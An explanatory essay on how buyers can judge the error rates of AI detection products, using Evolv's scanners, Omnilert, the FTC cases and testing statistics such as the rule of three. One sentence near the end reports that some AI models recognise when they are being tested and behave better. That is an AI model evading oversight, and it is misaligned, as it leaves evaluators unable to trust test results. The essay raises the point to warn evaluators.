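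### The FTC's complaint

In November 2024 the FTC alleged that Evolv had deceived customers about how well its Express scanner detected weapons and ignored harmless items, and about how its speed, false alarms and labour costs compared with those of metal detectors. The agency said that Express was in more than 800 schools across 40 states and that school systems made up half of Evolv's business.

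Ferguson, then one of the FTC's five commissioners, summarised the technical allegation. At average sensitivity, Express failed to detect guns and knives reliably. At higher settings it did better, but the false-alarm rate rose to as much as 50%. Each of Evolv's promises was perhaps true at some setting, but the FTC's point was that no customer could have them all at once.

The agency also disputed that Express was a new kind of device. In a passage quoted by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, the agency called the contrast between a "weapons detection" system and a metal detector "solely a marketing distinction", because Express detects only metal and can react to harmless metal objects. EFF adds that a typical Evolv contract cost five times as much as traditional metal detectors.

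Evolv paid no fine and settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court has decided whether they were true. The company said in SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry* (2024) that it disagreed with the allegations and that the FTC had not challenged "the fundamental effectiveness of our technology".

The FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) sets out the terms, which a judge signed that December. Evolv may no longer make claims about detection, false alarms, speed, labour costs or test results unless it has competent and reliable evidence for them. The order defines this as evidence that qualified people have gathered and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. A buyer could copy that definition into a request for proposals.

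The order also gave some schools the right to cancel their contracts, but not those that had run a pilot of at least 30 days before buying. Presumably the FTC thought these schools knew what they were getting. They probably did know about the queues and false alarms, but a month's pilot would have taught them almost nothing about what the scanner missed unless someone deliberately carried weapons through it.

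### The New York subway pilot

New York City ran a 30-day pilot of that kind at 20 subway stations in the summer of 2024. CBS News reported that the mayor, Eric Adams, expected the turnstiles themselves to detect guns one day. The police published the results in four sentences, two months after the pilot ended and after repeated requests from City & State (2024), a New York political magazine.

| New York subway pilot | Count |
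|---|---|
| Scans | 2,749 |
| False alarms | 118 (4.3% of scans) |
| Knives recovered | 12 |
| Guns recovered | 0 |

If the scanner sounded for all 12 knives, there were 130 alarms and about one in eleven was real. That is reasonable for a rare danger. The false-alarm rate of 4.3% is also far below what schools have reported, but students carry more ring binders, which can set off the scanner.

The Legal Aid Society, which represents poor New Yorkers and had opposed the scanners, called the pilot "objectively a failure", but the figures don't establish that. The 2,749 scans averaged fewer than five per station per day. If one rider in 5,000 carries a gun, the police would expect to scan fewer than one armed rider in the month, so even a perfect scanner would probably have found none.

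The figures also don't show that the scanner works. The police gave no sign of having checked the riders it cleared, so its miss rate for knives and guns is unknown. They didn't compare the scanner with officers searching bags at the same stations. ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* points out that they also left out how long each screening took, how many officers it needed and how many riders refused. Refusals matter because a rider with a gun had a strong reason to refuse. The police could have learned much more by sending plain-clothes officers carrying guns through the scanners a few dozen times.

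### Why so many schools kept the scanners

*States Push AI Weapons Detection as Part of School Safety* (Blad, 2026) reports that Evolv offered 65 school districts the chance to end their contracts and only five asked to do so.

*Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action*, by Cera and Koppelman, makes the fullest case for Evolv. They wrote it for Hunterbrook Media, whose affiliated investment fund owned Evolv shares at the time and would gain if readers believed it, but they quote named officials and records that anyone can check. The security director in Niagara Falls, New York, called Evolv's Express scanner "a huge deterrent" and liked that it shows guards where on the body an object is, while a metal detector just beeps. In November 2024 alone, Express flagged guns that students had brought to schools in Illinois, Kentucky and Pittsburgh, though the Pittsburgh school failed to confiscate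 the gun.

Some of these buyers had done their own tests. Lawrence Fernandez, who runs security for a school district in Madera, California, had law enforcement officers walk through with "every weapon imaginable" and learned that small knives could get past the lighter settings. In Rio Rancho, New Mexico, security staff test the equipment routinely. Such tests give a buyer better evidence than the public NCS4 report did, if someone records the items, the settings and the misses.

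The evidence for deterrence is harder to interpret. In Alexandria, Virginia, weapons-related incidents at secondary schools fell by 71% during a pilot. In Prince William County, schools found no guns in the scanners' first year, and finds of other weapons fell by 72%. Students may well have left their knives at home, but a scanner that misses most knives would also produce a year with few knives found, at least if it had replaced other ways of finding them. Evolv took high counts as proof of success and told investors that its scanners stopped 400 guns a day. If people treat a rise in the count as evidence of detection and a fall as evidence of deterrence, no result could count against the scanner. A school could distinguish deterrence from missed weapons by searching a random sample of the students whom the scanner clears, or by asking students anonymously whether they carry weapons.

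A scanner can deter students at first even if it is inaccurate. The deterrence lasts as long as students believe the scanner works, and several in Utica had found out that it didn't.

Records from Dorchester County, Maryland, show that Express raised 33,515 alerts in 145,460 scans over seven months, a rate of 23%. Of those alerts, 123 were for weapons, or about one in 272. At a school with 1,000 students, Dorchester's rate would mean about 230 false alarms each morning, compared with about 43 at the New York rate and about 500 at the 50% rate that the FTC cites. A guard who has searched 271 bags without finding a weapon is unlikely to search the next one carefully. Dorchester's administrators struggled with the false alarms, but one wrote in an email that "doing nothing was NOT an option," and they kept the scanners.

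I think that email contains the best argument for the schools.

Most American schools had no weapons screening before these scanners. According to federal figures that Blad cites, 6.2% of high schools ran daily metal detector checks in 2021–22. A scanner that finds most guns and about half of large knives is better than no check at all, and the remaining question is whether the money and the guards' time would do more good elsewhere. The case is much weaker for a stadium that drops its bag searches to install one. Metal detectors aren't perfect either. In April 2024 a student in Dallas carried a gun through one and shot a classmate. The school police attributed the missed gun to human error.

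A school may keep a scanner it is unhappy with, because if it cancels it has to pay for a replacement or explain to parents why the entrance is unguarded. Buyers also sometimes have warning before they sign. LPM News, a public radio newsroom in Louisville, Kentucky, reported on the criticisms of Evolv in May 2023, while the local school board was considering a contract. The board voted 6–1 that July to spend $11.7 million over two years.

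### Evolv since the settlement

Evolv appointed a new chief executive, John Kedzierski, soon after the settlement, and has grown quickly since. According to company figures in SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026), Evolv had about 9,200 units in use by August 2026 and served about 1,800 schools, more than twice the number in the FTC's complaint. It gained 70 customers in one quarter. Bloomberg Law's *Security Tech Firm Evolv Settles Investor Claims for $15 Million* (2026) reports that Evolv agreed in April 2026 to pay $15 million to investors who said it had misled them about its product, testing and accounts.

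Some schools may soon have to buy scanners. Blad reports that lawmakers in Georgia, South Carolina and Rhode Island proposed requiring weapons detection at public school entrances, and Georgia's bill passed the state House. Georgia would also accept ordinary metal detectors, though lawmakers mostly discussed the AI systems. AI detectors continue to find weapons, such as a loaded handgun in a Nashville student's backpack in March 2026. False alarms also continue, and officials in Charlotte, North Carolina, have students hold their laptops above their heads as they walk through the detectors.

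Other companies' detectors have had similar problems. In October 2025 police handcuffed a student in Baltimore County, Maryland, after a detection system flagged a crumpled Doritos bag as a gun. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) describes a school that had agreed to help train a new product, Wi-AI, and switched it off that November because it kept flagging everyday items as guns.

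### A favourable study of an AI security analyst

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) is much better evidence than the public NCS4 report. The alliance, an industry body for cloud computing, studied whether an AI product called Dropzone AI helps security analysts investigate alerts. It reported that analysts using the product finished 45 to 61% faster and were 22 to 29% more accurate.

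Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* describes how the researchers randomly assigned 148 security staff to work with either Dropzone or ordinary tools from Amazon and Microsoft. Everyone investigated the same two simulated alerts, one about unauthorised access to stored files and one about failed logins that suggested an attacker was trying out stolen passwords. The study therefore offers more than most sellers can, with a human baseline on identical cases and random assignment, which makes it unlikely that the better analysts all ended up in one group.

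The speed result is large and appeared on both alerts. The accuracy result is less clear. Virtualization Review reports accuracy of 97% against 86% on the first alert and 85% against 81% on the second. Neither the gaps of 11 and 4 percentage points nor the relative gains of about 13% and 5% match the advertised 22 to 29%. The alliance may have calculated its headline figure from another measure. If the percentages are shares of analysts who reached the right answer, the gap on the second alert is about three people out of 74, which could easily be due to chance.

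The alliance also reported that Dropzone helped analysts stay thorough when tired. Between the first and second alerts, completeness scores fell by 29% among analysts working manually and by 16% among those with AI. But one investigation probably didn't tire the analysts much, and the second alert may have been harder.

Most importantly, the researchers compared people who had AI with people who didn't. They didn't test Dropzone alone, so the study doesn't show what would happen if a company removed its analysts. The AI might do better by itself or much worse. Both scenarios also used alerts that had already been escalated for a human to confirm an attack. An AI working alone has to decide which alerts to dismiss, and it would miss attacks by dismissing real ones.

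Analysts with and without the AI were about equally confident in their findings, and Virtualization Review took this as a sign that the AI users weren't relying on the AI too much. A better test would be to have the AI occasionally give a wrong answer and count how many analysts catch it. The finding that 94% of the AI users came away with a more positive view of AI shows that they liked the product.

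Neither the alliance's announcement nor Virtualization Review named a funder. A buyer should ask who paid for the study and whether Dropzone, the only AI product tested, helped choose the alerts. Whatever the answers, the study is a fair reason to give analysts the tool and measure whether they work faster. If they do, a manager might need fewer analyst hours for each escalated alert. The study does not support closing alerts without an analyst.

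### What SOC 2 and ISO certificates attest

A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on how a company controls its own systems. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the criteria, which fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is compulsory. In a Type 1 report, the auditor judges whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, usually several months. For example, the auditor might sample employees who left and check whether each one lost access to customer data on time.

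The auditor judges processing integrity, which concerns whether processing is complete, valid and accurate, against objectives that the company has set for itself. Processing integrity sounds closest to what the buyer of a safety system needs, but the auditor can check a miss rate only if the company has promised one.

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. To certify a company, an auditor checks that it identifies risks to its information, chooses controls and reviews them regularly. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, does something similar for AI. A certified company has to assess the risks and effects of its AI systems and evaluate how they perform, but the standard sets no maximum error rate. A company whose scanner had a very high miss rate could keep its certificate if it measured that rate regularly and followed its procedure for responding to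 poor results.

A scanner company could therefore hold all three certificates even if its scanners missed every knife. A hospital still has good reason to ask whether the maker of its sepsis alarm will leak patients' records, and a SOC 2 report helps answer that. But the hospital would be wrong to treat the report as evidence that the alarm detects sepsis.

The US Transportation Security Administration certifies explosives scanners for checked luggage against secret detection standards. Evolv's approval is different. SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv eXpedite Receives DHS SAFETY Act Designation Alongside Evolv Express* (2026) reports that the company's bag scanner has joined Express as a "Qualified Anti-Terrorism Technology" under a federal programme. The programme mainly limits what a seller can owe in lawsuits after a terrorist attack. Officials consider evidence of effectiveness before granting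 the status, so it is some evidence that the scanners work, but it doesn't show a school how often they miss knives.

### accessiBe and automated compliance

Sellers of compliance tools often promise that their product will make the customer compliant, which is the conclusion a certificate would state. accessiBe sold accessWidget, an AI plug-in that adapts websites for people with disabilities, for example by describing pictures for blind visitors whose software reads pages aloud. The company claimed that the plug-in could make any website meet the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the usual technical standard.

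In January 2025 the FTC alleged that this was false or unsupported. It said the plug-in had failed to fix basic parts of some customers' sites, including menus, headings, tables and images. It also alleged that accessiBe had presented articles and reviews as independent opinions without disclosing its connections to the people behind them, much as Evolv allegedly did with the NCS4 report. accessiBe agreed to pay $1 million and to stop making such claims without evidence, and the FTC finalized the order that April.

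A website owner who checks the plug-in's work with another automatic tool can easily be falsely reassured. A simple checker can confirm that every picture has a description without testing whether the description is correct. If the plug-in fills in the fields the checker looks for, the site can pass even though a blind customer still can't use it.

A website owner, though, can test a plug-in more easily than a school can test a weapons scanner. Few people bring weapons into a school, and those who do hide them, whereas a broken menu stays in place and anyone can find it. An online pharmacy could pay a few people who use screen readers to try to order a prescription before it buys the plug-in and again afterwards. This would take an afternoon and would let the pharmacy compare the results on its own site.

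## Setting an acceptable error rate and calculating how much testing it takes

A school testing a weapons scanner might carry 20 knives through it and hear the alarm every time. Whether 20 trials are enough depends on the miss rate the school can accept. If the school chooses that rate after a demonstration it liked, it will be tempted to choose one that the scanner meets.

### Writing down the harms

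Before looking at products, a buyer should write down what the function is, what harm a miss and a false alarm would each do, how often the current process misses, and the highest miss rate the buyer will tolerate. Two incidents with the same product suggest that even the items that may seem obvious are worth writing down.

Omnilert sells software that looks for guns in security camera video. Nashville's school district agreed in 2023 to pay $1 million for two years of the software, according to Gizmodo's *School's AI Gun Detector Failed to Detect Gun in Nashville School Shooting*. On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School, killing one classmate and wounding another before he shot himself. The software raised no alarm until armed police officers arrived. Musa reports for CNN that district officials blamed the gunman's distance from the cameras,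 while Omnilert's chief executive said the gun had not been visible.

The chief executive also told Gizmodo that the system had not failed to recognise a gun. He is right if its function is to recognise guns that a camera can see, but Antioch was a miss if its function is to warn a school about a gunman. The miss rate for warnings has to include every gun in a pocket or a blind spot. A seller will probably test recognition, but students need the warning, which also depends on where the school puts its cameras. A district that had written down that it needed a warning could have asked how much of each building the cameras covered. Landymore reported in Futurism that a student wounded at Antioch has sued Omnilert and the installer, so a court may have to consider what the product was supposed to do.

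The false alarm happened in Baltimore County, where Omnilert's software mistook a Doritos bag for a gun. On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, 16, put the empty bag in his pocket after football practice at Kenwood High School. He told The Banner, a Baltimore news site, that minutes later several police officers pointed guns at him and searched him. According to Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School* (2025), the school's safety officials had quickly worked out there was no weapon, but administrators miscommunicated and the police responded anyway. The superintendent defended the system, and district officials later told The Banner that retraining was needed. The next month, another Omnilert alert in the same county brought police to a school where they found no weapon, according to Hoodline's *False Alarm at Parkville High School Questions AI Security* (2025).

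A false alarm from a bag scanner usually takes up two minutes of a guard's time. At Kenwood, a false alarm led to guns being drawn on a boy because of how people responded. The buyer's description of the harm should therefore include the planned response: who checks the alert, who can cancel it, and how the cancellation reaches the police.

The human baseline sets a first limit on the miss rate, since a replacement that misses more than the staff do makes things worse. The total harm may set a stricter limit. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026) calculates the tolerable miss rate by dividing the annual loss the organisation will accept by the annual loss if it caught nothing. The loss if it caught nothing is the number of cases in a year, multiplied by the share that are dangerous and by the loss from each miss. In the worked example, a process handling 300 cases a day needs no check,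 but at 1,644 a day the check has to stop 75% of the dangerous cases. Only the volume has changed, so a miss rate that is acceptable in a small pilot may be unacceptable after a full rollout.

The limit applies to the whole system, including the people. In the same example, reviewers stop 85% of the dangerous cases that the software flags, so the software has to flag 88% of all dangerous cases for the two together to stop 75%. An organisation that doesn't want to put a price on a death can instead set a maximum number of misses a year.

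### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a group of courthouses scans a million bags a year and one bag in 1,000 contains a weapon. The scanners catch 95% of the weapons and have a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| No weapon | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 alarms, or about 9%, are real. Most people who hear "95%" and "1%" expect a much higher share because they overlook the base rate, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Harmless bags outnumber dangerous ones by 999 to 1, so even a 1% error rate on harmless bags produces far more false alarms than the weapons produce real ones.

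In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) applied this arithmetic to software that watches computer networks for attackers. He concluded that the false-alarm rate limits such software's performance more than its ability to spot intrusions does. The same is true of the courthouse scanner. Catching every weapon would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 8.7% to 9.1%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 49%.

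The schools in Dorchester County, Maryland, found weapons in about one of every 1,200 scans, so their base rate was at least that high and possibly close to the courthouses'. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, their Evolv scanners would have raised about 12 false alarms for each weapon they found, instead of 271.

This also explains how a seller can truthfully report that 99% of a scanner's alarms were real. If half the bags in the seller's test contain weapons, the courthouse scanner will produce 95 real alarms for every false one. If the bags at the courthouse are similar to those in the test, the miss rate and false-alarm rate will carry over, but the share of real alarms won't. A buyer should ask for the two error rates and use them with its own base rate to calculate that share.

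A low share of real alarms may still be tolerable, depending on how people respond to each alarm. The courthouses would have 30 alarms a day in total, and guards could open 30 bags without much trouble, but 30 armed police responses a day would be intolerable. The right sensitivity setting also depends on how much harm a false alarm does. If a higher setting catches ten more weapons a year and causes 10,000 more false alarms, it is worth using only if missing a weapon does more harm than 1,000 false alarms. People will disagree about that number, but they can debate it before anyone buys a scanner.

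### How many dangerous cases a test needs

Call the true miss rate *p*. The chance that a system catches one randomly chosen dangerous case is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it catches *n* of them in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the miss rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This result is called the rule of three. After *n* dangerous cases without a miss, the miss rate could still be as high as 3/*n*.

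Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) credits a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand with formalising the rule, and applies it to red-team tests, in which people try to make an AI model misbehave. The table gives exact figures. Its last column assumes that an organisation waits for dangerous cases to arise naturally, at a rate of one in 1,000.

| Dangerous cases, none missed | Upper bound on the miss rate | Ordinary cases needed to meet that many |
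|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 20,000 |
| 59 | 5% | 59,000 |
| 299 | 1% | 299,000 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | about 3 million |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | about 30 million |

So the school with 20 clean walkthroughs can rule out only a miss rate above about 14%. A scanner that missed one knife in ten would pass the same test about one time in eight.

Only the dangerous cases count towards the miss rate. Suppose a seller reports a pilot of 10,000 bags with no known misses. If one bag in 1,000 contains a weapon, the pilot included about ten weapons, and catching all ten gives an upper bound of 26% on the miss rate, not the 0.03% obtained by dividing three by 10,000. Even the 26% bound assumes that somebody checked the bags the scanner cleared. The New York subway pilot had the same problem.

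When a danger is rare, waiting for real cases takes too long, so the tester has to plant dangerous cases. A few staff with a box of knives can produce 299 of them in a couple of days, whereas a courthouse scanning 500 bags a day would need more than a year and a half to encounter that many.

Showing a miss rate below 1% takes at least 299 cases, and 299 is enough only if the system misses none of them. If it misses one, the test takes 473 cases, and if it misses two, 628. The tester has to fix the number in advance. Someone who plans 299 cases, sees one miss and then continues to 473 gives a bad system a second chance to pass, which raises the risk of passing a system with a 1% miss rate from 5% to nearly 8%.

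Good systems can fail such a test too. A system with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 dangerous cases without a miss. To give it an 80% chance of passing, the tester needs about 1,900 cases and has to allow up to 12 misses.

These numbers look discouraging because the target is strict. If the guards miss 30% of weapons, nine catches out of nine are enough to show that the scanner's miss rate is lower. Even if the scanner misses 4 weapons in 40, the upper bound on its miss rate is about 21%, which is still below 30%. A small organisation can manage 40 planted cases, but it also has to measure the guards properly, because 12 misses in 40 are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 17% to 47%.

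A seller's result can't be used in these calculations unless it includes the number of dangerous cases tested and the number missed. Kaur, who works for the research arm of a security company, reviewed nine public safety documents about leading AI models and found only one result reported with both exact counts.

### Targets too strict to test

Making the acceptable error rate ten times lower requires ten times as many test cases, so some targets are too strict to verify by testing. Engineers worked this out for aircraft long before the question came up for AI.

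Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One such computer would run for an average of ten billion hours, or more than a million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 computers at once would cut the average wait to 114 years. Repairing each fault as it appears would also take too long. For one program with a known history of faults, Butler and Finelli estimated that finding the last fault that mattered would take 340,000 years.

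A target of one failure per billion hours isn't absurd. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting it would still have roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. They also argue that someone who has watched a system run for 1,000 hours without failing, and knows nothing else about it, should give it an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To give it an even chance of lasting a billion hours, that person would first have to watch it run for a billion hours without failing.

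*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Road crashes in the United States kill 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show at 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars kill people at about the human rate, measuring that rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

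The 400-year estimate depends heavily on fleet size. In an exchange on an engineers' mailing list, Derek Jones called the figure "just silly" and calculated that 100,000 cars driving an hour on each working day would cover the distance in 14 years. They would pass 275 million miles in under six months. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking what anyone can know before allowing mass operation. Jones's fleet would supply the evidence, but only after 100,000 unproven cars were on the road. That may be an acceptable risk, and another report from the same institute, RAND, favoured early adoption to make roads safer sooner, but the first passengers and pedestrians would bear the risk on behalf of later ones.

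Bag scanners and sepsis alarms are far from these limits. Nobody expects a scanner to miss only one weapon in a billion, and testing for a miss rate of 5% or 1% takes dozens or hundreds of planted cases. Kaur makes a similar point about AI models. A test with 520 prompts is quite good evidence about a harm that occurs once in 100 prompts, but if the harm occurs once in 1,000, the test will find no harm 59% of the time. The million-year calculations matter when one miss could be catastrophic and the system would act alone. A seller who cites them to excuse not providing a miss rate is misusing them.

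### Ways round the limit

The calculations so far use only a system's test results. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes conservative Bayesian inference, a method for including earlier evidence. For example, an assessor might be 80% confident, based on how the engineers designed and checked the system, that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses. Many sets of beliefs about the failure rate fit that statement, and the method picks the one that gives the most pessimistic result after testing. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, offer this method as an answer to the mileage problem. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) agrees that it could make the amount of testing feasible if confidence is already fairly high.

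That condition is demanding. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of someone who needs a system to last a million hours but can test it for only 1,000. To conclude that the system will last that long, that person more or less has to believe it before testing starts. AECL was sure of the Therac-25's software before it had good reason to be, and putting its one-in-a-hundred-billion figure into a Bayesian formula would only have disguised the guess. An organisation buying an AI detector usually knows less about how the detector works than AECL knew about its own code, so the buyer should rarely claim much prior confidence.

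Counting something more common than the worst outcome can also greatly reduce the testing needed. *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (Bishop, 2016) suggests measuring crashes instead of deaths, since seat belts and airbags will still stop most crashes from killing anyone. About a million miles would then be enough, which 100 cars can drive in a year. Kalra and Paddock themselves say that a few million miles could be enough to assess crashes and injuries. Measuring crashes works if they lead to deaths about as often as they do with human drivers. A self-driving car that avoided minor bumps but occasionally failed to see a pedestrian at full speed would look safer than it was. Substitute measures can also mislead in weapons screening, where the Evolv scanner's good results on guns did not predict its results on knives.

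Another solution is to design the system so that no single component has to be nearly perfect. Bishop's *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* questions whether the software has to be that reliable at all. British nuclear inspectors took this approach when they drafted guidance in 1991. According to Littlewood and Strigini, plant designers could never assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed, so any stricter target needed a separate safety mechanism. This approach can greatly reduce the testing required. If two checks each miss 1% of dangerous cases and fail independently, together they miss one in 10,000. Testing the two checks separately takes 598 clean cases in total, against nearly 30,000 for a single check that good. Most of that reduction depends on the checks failing independently.

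A safety case can combine all these kinds of evidence in one written argument, along with the limits on where people may use the system and the fallback if it fails. It can also require less evidence at first. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how this could work for a new aircraft. Before the first passenger flights, the maker needs only enough confidence to cover a few aircraft for six months. If no failure occurs in that time, those months become evidence for flying a larger fleet over the next six.

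Engineers disagree about how far such arguments can go. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complained that hardly anyone had collected data on whether recommended engineering practices lead to fewer failures. Some practitioners they respect would drop the probabilities, because people are tempted to fool themselves when they are required to meet a number that nobody can demonstrate. Littlewood and Strigini would keep them, because a calculation is useful even when it shows little ground for confidence. They also reject the idea of a universal limit on what testing can prove. Fast computers can now simulate vast numbers of cases, but the doubt is then about the simulator and whatever decides which answers were correct.

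### Tests that resemble each other more than real life

The rule of three assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the dangerous cases the system will face. Testers rarely have such a sample. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real requests to chatbots and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real ones. The real requests came from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show how well the test prompts represent attackers.

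Gaps in testing also matter more for software than for a bridge. Engineers can load a bridge with more weight than it will ever carry and infer that lighter traffic is safe. Littlewood and Strigini explain that software usually has no such measure of stress, and that it fails on particular combinations of events that are not obvious. For example, a scanner that detects a large knife in an empty bag may miss the same knife beside an umbrella.

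*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) suggests that if testers know how the mix of cases in a test differs from real life, they can correct for it by reweighting the results. Suppose a scanner catches all of 200 guns but misses 40 of 100 knives, for an overall miss rate of 13%. If four in five weapons at the school are knives, the miss rate there will be about 32%. Reweighting can't account for a kind of weapon that nobody tested.

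Test cases can also be too alike to count separately. Carrying the same knife through a scanner 299 times, in the same pocket, is closer to one test than to 299. Similar cases are especially easy to overcount in video, because a ten-second clip of a man holding a gun contains about 300 frames. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), on laser sensors for cars, applies the rule of three to independent units, each of which may be a whole recorded sequence.

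When test cases come in groups of *m* similar ones, statisticians roughly correct for the similarity by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *r* measures how strongly results within a group agree (from 0 to 1). Kaur calculates that with groups of 25 and an *r* of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. A test of 299 cases then gives about as much evidence as 88 independent cases, and if none fail, the upper bound on the error rate is about 3.4% instead of 1%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) adds that consecutive failures call for more additional testing than the same number of scattered failures.

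### What an update does to old evidence

Sellers update AI products often, sometimes without telling the customer. Strictly, a test is evidence only about the version tested, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* makes this a condition for relying on test results. Most updates probably improve the product, but Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix can make a system worse by any amount, and that the only way to gain confidence in a fix seems to be running the software for a long time without a failure. They report that in some large, old systems, the next fix was as likely to do harm as good.

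Discarding all the earlier evidence seems wasteful if a system's operating conditions have changed only a little. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much of it an assessor can keep. In its example, a self-driving car has driven in a city through the winter and now has to drive there in summer. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, because bad conditions are less common. On those assumptions, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure are worth about 120 summer ones. Each additional winter scenario adds less, because winter driving can't remove the doubt about whether summer is more dangerous.

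Only the season changed in that example. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software changes for later work, so their figure of 120 isn't a discount rate for model updates. An organisation with no basis for its own estimate should treat an updated model as a new product and test it again.

Retesting after an update is harder for some systems than for others. A hospital that has stored 300 old sepsis cases can run a new version on them overnight, as long as the seller hasn't trained the model on the same cases. A school has to send people through the scanner again. Both customers need to know when an update happens, so the contract should require the seller to notify them of each one and let them keep the old version until the new one has passed.

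### People who look for the gap

An average miss rate can understate the risk for a security function because attackers can choose weapons the system misses. Suppose a scanner misses 1% of weapons, all of them the same model of folding knife. Its miss rate is 1% as long as people carry whatever they happen to own, but once word gets round, it is 100% for anyone who buys that knife. The students in Utica who walked through Evolv's scanner with knives had learned something about its miss rate that an average would not have shown.

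A fixed set of test cases, however large, is weak evidence of how a system will hold up against an opponent like that. The alternative is to hire people to break the system and let them adapt as they learn. Kaur shows that if the testers would break 90% of unsafe systems but only 10% of acceptable ones, a single campaign that fails to break the system is as informative as about 4,400 fixed prompts aimed at a one-in-1,000 harm. If they would break nearly all systems of either kind, or hardly any, their result is almost uninformative. The buyer should therefore have the same team attack a system with known weaknesses first, to find out whether it can break one.

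When an expert makes 100 attempts, each building on the last, the attempts count as one trial, because an independent repetition requires a new team starting from scratch. Some AI models can also recognise a test and behave better during it, which makes a test with no failures even weaker evidence of safety.

### Two layers that miss the same cases

Multiplying the miss rates of two checks gives their combined miss rate only if their errors are unrelated. In that case, two checks that each miss 10% of weapons would together miss 1%, or 10 of every 1,000. If both miss the same weapons, 100 get through, because the second check catches nothing that the first missed.

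In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption on ordinary software by giving a million inputs to each of 27 versions of one program, as Butler and Finelli recount. On average, a version failed on seven inputs in 10,000. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain, and other researchers later found the same. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even when the programmers never influenced each other, because some inputs are harder than others. If one version fails on an input, that input is probably hard, so the next version is more likely to fail on it too. A knife lying flat under a laptop is hard to spot for both the scanner and the guard checking its image. Two AI checkers built on the same underlying model probably have even more in common.

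Testing can miss this overlap for decades. Butler and Finelli imagine program versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the versions were independent, two would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually fail together once in ten million hours, engineers could test them for 100 years and most likely never see it happen.

When two checks each miss 5% or 10% of cases, the overlap in what they miss is easy to measure. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* plants cases and tests the second check only on those that got past the first. But if the first check misses 10% of 299 planted weapons, only about 30 reach the second. Even if the second check catches them all, it could still miss up to 9.5% of the weapons that get past the first.

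It is simpler to get an overall figure by testing the two checks as one system. If testers send through 299 suitably varied weapons and none gets past both the scanner and the guard, they can be 95% confident that the pair misses at most 1%, however much the two checks' errors overlap. This result applies only to the pair, so a manager who later wants to remove the guard has to test the scanner on its own.

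## Testing the system on the organisation's own cases

A school can test a weapons scanner by sending staff through it with knives in their pockets. It also needs to test the scanner on ordinary students, because that is the only way to find out how often their ring binders and laptops set it off. A hospital can't deliberately cause sepsis to test a sepsis alarm, so it has to test the alarm on the patients it already has.

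Local validation means testing a system on the cases of the organisation that will use it. It has three steps, and a system that fails one shouldn't go on to the next. The organisation first runs the system on old records. It then holds a silent trial, in which the system scores live cases but nobody sees or acts on the scores. Finally, it compares outcomes with and without the system, ideally in a controlled trial.

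| | Old records | Silent trial | Comparison of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
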